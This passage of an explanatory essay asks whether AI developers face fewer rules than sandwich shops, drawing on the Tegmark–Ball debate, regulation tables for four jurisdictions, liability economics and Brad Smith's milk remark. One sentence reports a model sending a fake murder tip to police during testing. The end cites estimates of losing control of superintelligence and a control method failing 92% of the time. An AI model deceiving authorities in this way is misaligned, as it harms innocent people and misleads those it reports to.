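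The EU had the best legal grounds to intervene. OpenAI had to assess and reduce systemic risks before offering the model in Europe, and the Commission could have demanded that it withdraw the model if the dangers were serious enough. Even in the EU, OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the risk was acceptable. British law had no specific rules on deceptive models, and China's rules did not matter because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there.

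So the company stopped the release because of its own standards, and probably no law would have stopped it in time. A sandwich shop has less discretion, because selling spoiled chicken is illegal whatever the shop's own standards are.

### The developer's results on the six tests

The results for September 2023, when China's rules had just begun, were as follows.

| Test | US | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
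| Permission to start | No. | No. | No. | Partly. Training needed no permit, but online services needed ordinary internet registration or licences. |
| Product check before sale | No. | No. | No. | Yes, in practice, for public services that could influence opinion. |
| Inspection | No routine inspection. The FTC could investigate suspected breaches. | Only for personal data. | Only for personal data. | Yes. |
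| Power to stop | Limited. The FTC could act under consumer law. | Only under general law, as in Italy. | Only under general law, mainly on data. | Yes. |
| Duty to disclose | No AI-specific duty. | Only for personal data. | Only for personal data. | Yes, including labels on some AI-generated content. |
| Liability | Yes, but largely untested. | Yes, but largely untested. | Yes, but largely untested. | Yes, but largely untested. |

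By December 2026, the rules had changed most in the EU. In the United States, state law had begun to require disclosures from developers. Ordinary lawsuits could also be expensive. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. A new EU directive also treats software as a product, so people injured by software need not prove carelessness. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

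| Test | US | EU | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | No. | No, but developers must notify the Commission about the largest models. | No. | Partly, as in 2023. |
| Product check before sale | No legal duty. Federal testing is voluntary on paper. | No. | No. | Yes, in practice, for public services that could influence opinion. |
| Inspection | No routine inspection. The outside audits are voluntary. | Yes. The Commission can demand records and evaluate models. | Only for personal data. Model testing is voluntary. | Yes. |
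| Power to stop | Limited. No AI-specific power to block a release is in force. | Yes, since August 2026. | Only under general law. | Yes. |
| Duty to disclose | Yes, under state law. California's is in force and New York's starts in January 2027. | Yes. | No AI-specific duty. | Yes, with wider labelling rules since September 2025. |
| Liability | Yes, but the law on harm caused by models is unsettled. | Yes, and stricter for products sold after 9 December. | Yes, but the law on software is unsettled. | Yes, but the law is still developing. |

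## Is a sandwich shop a fair thing to compare an AI company with?

Marietje Schaake objected to the comparison within minutes of its first known use. She followed Leahy on *Amanpour* in May 2023 and did not accept that AI was "entirely a lawless space". She said discrimination is still illegal when an AI system does it, but asked whether anybody would find out.

Schaake worked at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. According to PBS's transcript, she also said Congress was doing too little, and she called it unacceptable that companies could experiment on the public in real time. She rejected Leahy's claim that there were no rules at all, but shared much of his complaint. She worried, for example, that a system trained on biased data could mistreat black people, while only the company that built it could see how.

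Problems can be easier to detect in a sandwich shop than in an AI system. A health inspector can see that a kitchen has no sink or check the temperature of the chicken, but a job applicant whom an AI system has unfairly rejected may never learn that one was used to assess her application.

### The computers that deliver the ham

The fullest public argument about the sandwich line is in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a Doom Debates podcast episode released on 21 November 2025. It is also Tegmark's earliest known use of the line, shortly before his remarks of December 2025. Tegmark defended FLI's recent call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. He debated Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action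 Plan.

Tegmark asked whether it was reasonable to have fewer regulations on superintelligence than on sandwiches. Ball first answered that America over-regulates sandwiches, according to the transcript of *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* published by the podcast's host, Shapira. He may be right, but sandwich shops would still be more regulated than AI companies, and the remedy might be to relax the rules for the shops.

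Ball's second answer was better. He said a restaurant uses computers for many things, including getting ham and bread delivered, but the authorities regulate the restaurant, not the computers used for those deliveries. Ball thinks AI models, like computers, are a general-purpose technology with so many uses that no single set of safety rules would suit them all. He would apply rules where a model's output is used in the physical world. To prevent an AI-designed pandemic, for example, he would regulate high-security laboratories and make companies that manufacture DNA to order check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen.

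Others make similar arguments. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, points out that the FDA already regulates software in medical devices and the Federal Communications Commission regulates telecoms software. He thinks a single "FDA for AI systems" would be impractical. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it like a separate species. Tegmark, by contrast, told Ball that superintelligent robots able to build more robots would be "a new species".

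Tegmark replied to the ham argument by imagining OpenAI across the street from the sandwich shop. He said that if the company had built superintelligence that year, which he thought very unlikely, it could have legally released it. Ball's approach works well when a regulated business stands between the model and the person it might hurt, as a restaurant stands between the delivery software and the customer, but less well when the model does the harm itself. In October 2026 Anthropic said that one of its models had sent a fake murder tip to the police during testing (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). No hospital, bank or restaurant was using the model at the time, so there was no other business to regulate.

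Governments can also regulate a general-purpose technology where it is produced. Electricity has many uses, but a nuclear power station needs a licence regardless of how its customers use the power.

### Tegmark narrows the claim

Later in the debate, Tegmark said that America had no binding regulations on AI. Ball replied that there were "tons of binding regulations on Frontier AI in America", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a fuller transcript. Ball had not named any when Tegmark narrowed his claim, saying that no binding rule stopped a company from launching a model. Tegmark said that AI companies might be liable afterwards, but a drug company has to go to the FDA first.

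Tegmark's narrower claim no longer says that AI companies operate without rules. Consumer protection law and ordinary liability already applied to them, and California's SB 53 would take effect six weeks later. The narrower claim also removes most of the basis for comparing them with sandwich shops, because nobody approves a new sandwich or a new AI model before its release. Tegmark told Ball that nobody can open a restaurant without FDA approval, but the FDA does not approve restaurants.

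Tegmark still maintained two claims. The first was that no American law required a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a model, however dangerous it might be. The second was that New York can refuse a sandwich shop its permit, while no American authority could refuse one to OpenAI. The first claim compares AI with medicines rather than sandwich shops, and Tegmark has continued to use that comparison. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he was still asking for an "FDA for AI" in September 2026.

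One of Ball's two main objections to such an agency was that it would have nothing definite to check. He said the Federal Aviation Administration asks a manufacturer for specific statements about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody has comparable standards for a model that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that the company should work out how to make its case, and that the agency could demand more for riskier systems, as drug regulators do for opioids compared with cough medicine. He would be happy to start with one requirement, a good quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government.

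But Tegmark also said he thought nobody could yet make that case for superintelligence. His approval process would therefore in effect ban the most advanced systems, at least for a while. This is a weak point in the restaurant analogy, because the owners of a sandwich shop can find out what the inspector wants, buy a sink and a better fridge, and open.

Ball's other objection was political. He said he would not worry much about a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support it. He expected the justices to clear a future GPT-7 unanimously. But a real agency would probably have broader duties, and people whose jobs or businesses a model threatened could use the agency to block a useful product. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law paper by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues written after Biden's 2023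 order, raises a related concern that licensing could protect the largest AI companies from competitors. Russell's answer, that thousands of restaurants open every year despite needing permits, is only partial, because a safety case for a frontier model would cost much more than a restaurant permit.

### Who would pay for a $100 trillion pandemic?

Ball thought companies should be free to release new technology as long as they were not reckless or grossly negligent. If people got hurt, they could sue. He pointed out that OpenAI, Google and others already faced lawsuits over physical harm their chatbots had allegedly caused, and he expected the companies to lose some of them.

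Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone was extinct. Ball accepted the point and gave a less extreme example, in which someone uses an OpenAI model to create a pandemic, a court decides that the company was reckless, and the damage comes to $100 trillion. The victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover only a small part of their losses.

The threat of a lawsuit would also be too weak to make the company take enough care beforehand. If the company is worth $1 trillion and a planned release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing the pandemic, the expected damage to the world is $100 billion. The company's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the risk, even though that would prevent far more than $2 billion in expected damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

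Ball agreed that such tail risks (unlikely harms too large for the responsible company to pay for) are a classic reason to make rules in advance. He and Tegmark disagreed about which tail risks were credible and whether the rules should apply to the model or the laboratory.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, has more faith in lawsuits. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that liability works before harm occurs as well as after, because investors avoid products that could lead to ruinous claims. She credits lawsuits with making cars safer and forcing drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She would strengthen existing law and add safety rules to it, but she opposes replacing it with a special regime for AI.

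Her argument is persuasive for harms that a company could pay for. It is less persuasive for a catastrophe, because investors cannot lose more than they put in and may accept a small chance of losing it all in return for a large profit. They have kept funding companies whose own leaders warn of disaster.

Liability suits a sandwich shop much better than it suits an AI company. Even a bad outbreak of food poisoning usually affects a limited number of people, and the shop can buy insurance against their claims. New York still inspects the shop every year. Perhaps the best argument for the comparison is that the city takes precautions against a harm that lawsuits could mostly handle, while the United States has few binding precautions against AI harms that lawsuits could not.

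### Can standards wait for experience?

Ball described how America usually regulates a technology. Companies build it, people start using it, and some get hurt and sue. Over time, engineers, companies and courts settle on standards that work, and governments write them into law. He thought officials who wrote the standards first, without practical experience, tended to make them unrealistic and burdensome. In a later interview, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (80000_Hours, 2025), he said government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

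Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars and for fire. Seat belts and speed limits came after many people had died in cars. He was content to let driverless cars and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, develop the same way. But he said that nobody would sell hydrogen bombs in supermarkets and wait for a nuclear war before regulating them. He thought superintelligence was also too powerful to risk even one mistake.

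Ball had already said that he expected standards for general AI models to develop gradually, over the next decade or longer. When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence arrived, Ball conceded that it might. He told 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was at least 80%, but he doubts that it will be dangerous in the way Tegmark fears.

Ball does not always wait for people to get hurt before he supports regulation. In the spring of 2024 he opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic risks, because he was not convinced that the next models would help anyone make a bioweapon. He said he would reconsider if a model could reason carefully through a problem. Around the time the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released such a model, o1, which was much better at biology and hacking than earlier models. Ball later supported SB 53 because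 he could now see the steps by which a model's abilities could lead to a virus in a laboratory. He said nobody had shown him the steps that would lead to human extinction.

Tegmark replied with the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. He said its makers would not have sold it if they had known it could stop babies' limbs from growing. He also said it had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, a figure that is far too high. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, and American officials counted 17 cases.

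The American number was so low largely because the FDA had refused to approve the drug for sale. The true history therefore supports Tegmark's case for approval before release better than his invented disaster does. It also gives Ball some support, because Congress first required drug companies to show the FDA that their products were safe in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people in 1937.

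### Milk and washing machines

In October 2026 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the BBC that a washing machine had more safety rules than AI. He added that every carton of milk was subject to "safety rules and inspection". The headline of Revell's *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (2026) compares the number of rules for AI and milk, but Smith had made that comparison only with the washing machine.

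Milk is a better example than a sandwich for anyone who wants approval before release, because the product itself has to be tested. American dairies must test every tanker of raw milk for certain antibiotics before they process it. The washing machine is a worse example, because in Britain and the EU the manufacturer normally declares that its own machine meets the safety rules, and no official has to approve it first.

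Smith wanted an emergency brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems. Constantin reports that he also wanted government evaluators to approve frontier models before release, and considered this the most important of the three measures. Microsoft could afford such a process more easily than a small competitor, so Guha and colleagues' warning about licensing applies to his proposal too. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that a few days earlier, one of the so-called godfathers of AI had also said that AI should be treated like medicine or aviation.

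### What counting rules can show

RegData is the best-known attempt to count American regulations. It comes from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, a research group that generally favours lighter regulation. The software searches federal regulations for words that usually signal a duty or a ban, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited", and estimates which industries each passage affects. Researchers can use it to show that federal agencies have written more rules for one industry than for another, or that an industry's rules have grown in number.

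A count of requirements in federal regulations would not settle whether sandwich shops are more regulated than AI companies. Most of the rules for a New York sandwich shop are in city and state codes, which a federal count leaves out. The same count would miss California's SB 53 and every court decision on liability. Frontier AI developers do not have their own category in the standard list of industries, so a researcher would have to count them with other software or data companies. Each "must" also counts the same, whether it requires a sign above a sink or years of clinical trials.

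Governments can also control companies heavily with few published rules. In July 2026, three months before his remark about milk, Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules. The government had just taken abrupt export-control actions that affected Anthropic and OpenAI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Brad Smith*. In September the White House asked both companies to hold back models. Unlike export controls, a request isn't legally enforceable, but either can delay a product. Smith's two complaints are compatible, because a company can have few safety rules to follow and still face government intervention without warning.

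Counting rules can also make an industry look more regulated than it is. Anyone counting rules in early 2026 would have included all of the EU's duties for the largest models, although the Commission could not yet fine a developer that ignored them.

A rule can also be strict and well enforced but aimed at the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues give the example of bioweapons, where licensing AI models may do little to prevent an attack if laboratories and suppliers of raw materials are easier to control than the models. They found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as the chatbots in one widely reported study, though that was before o1 changed Ball's mind. Food rules, such as the limit on fridge temperature, address a simpler problem.

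People who make the sandwich comparison usually mean that AI has too few rules for the harm it could do. Whether they are right depends on how likely that harm is, and Tegmark and Ball gave very different estimates. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% if nothing like an FDA for AI exists. He cited a calculation he did with students, in which one popular control method failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot.
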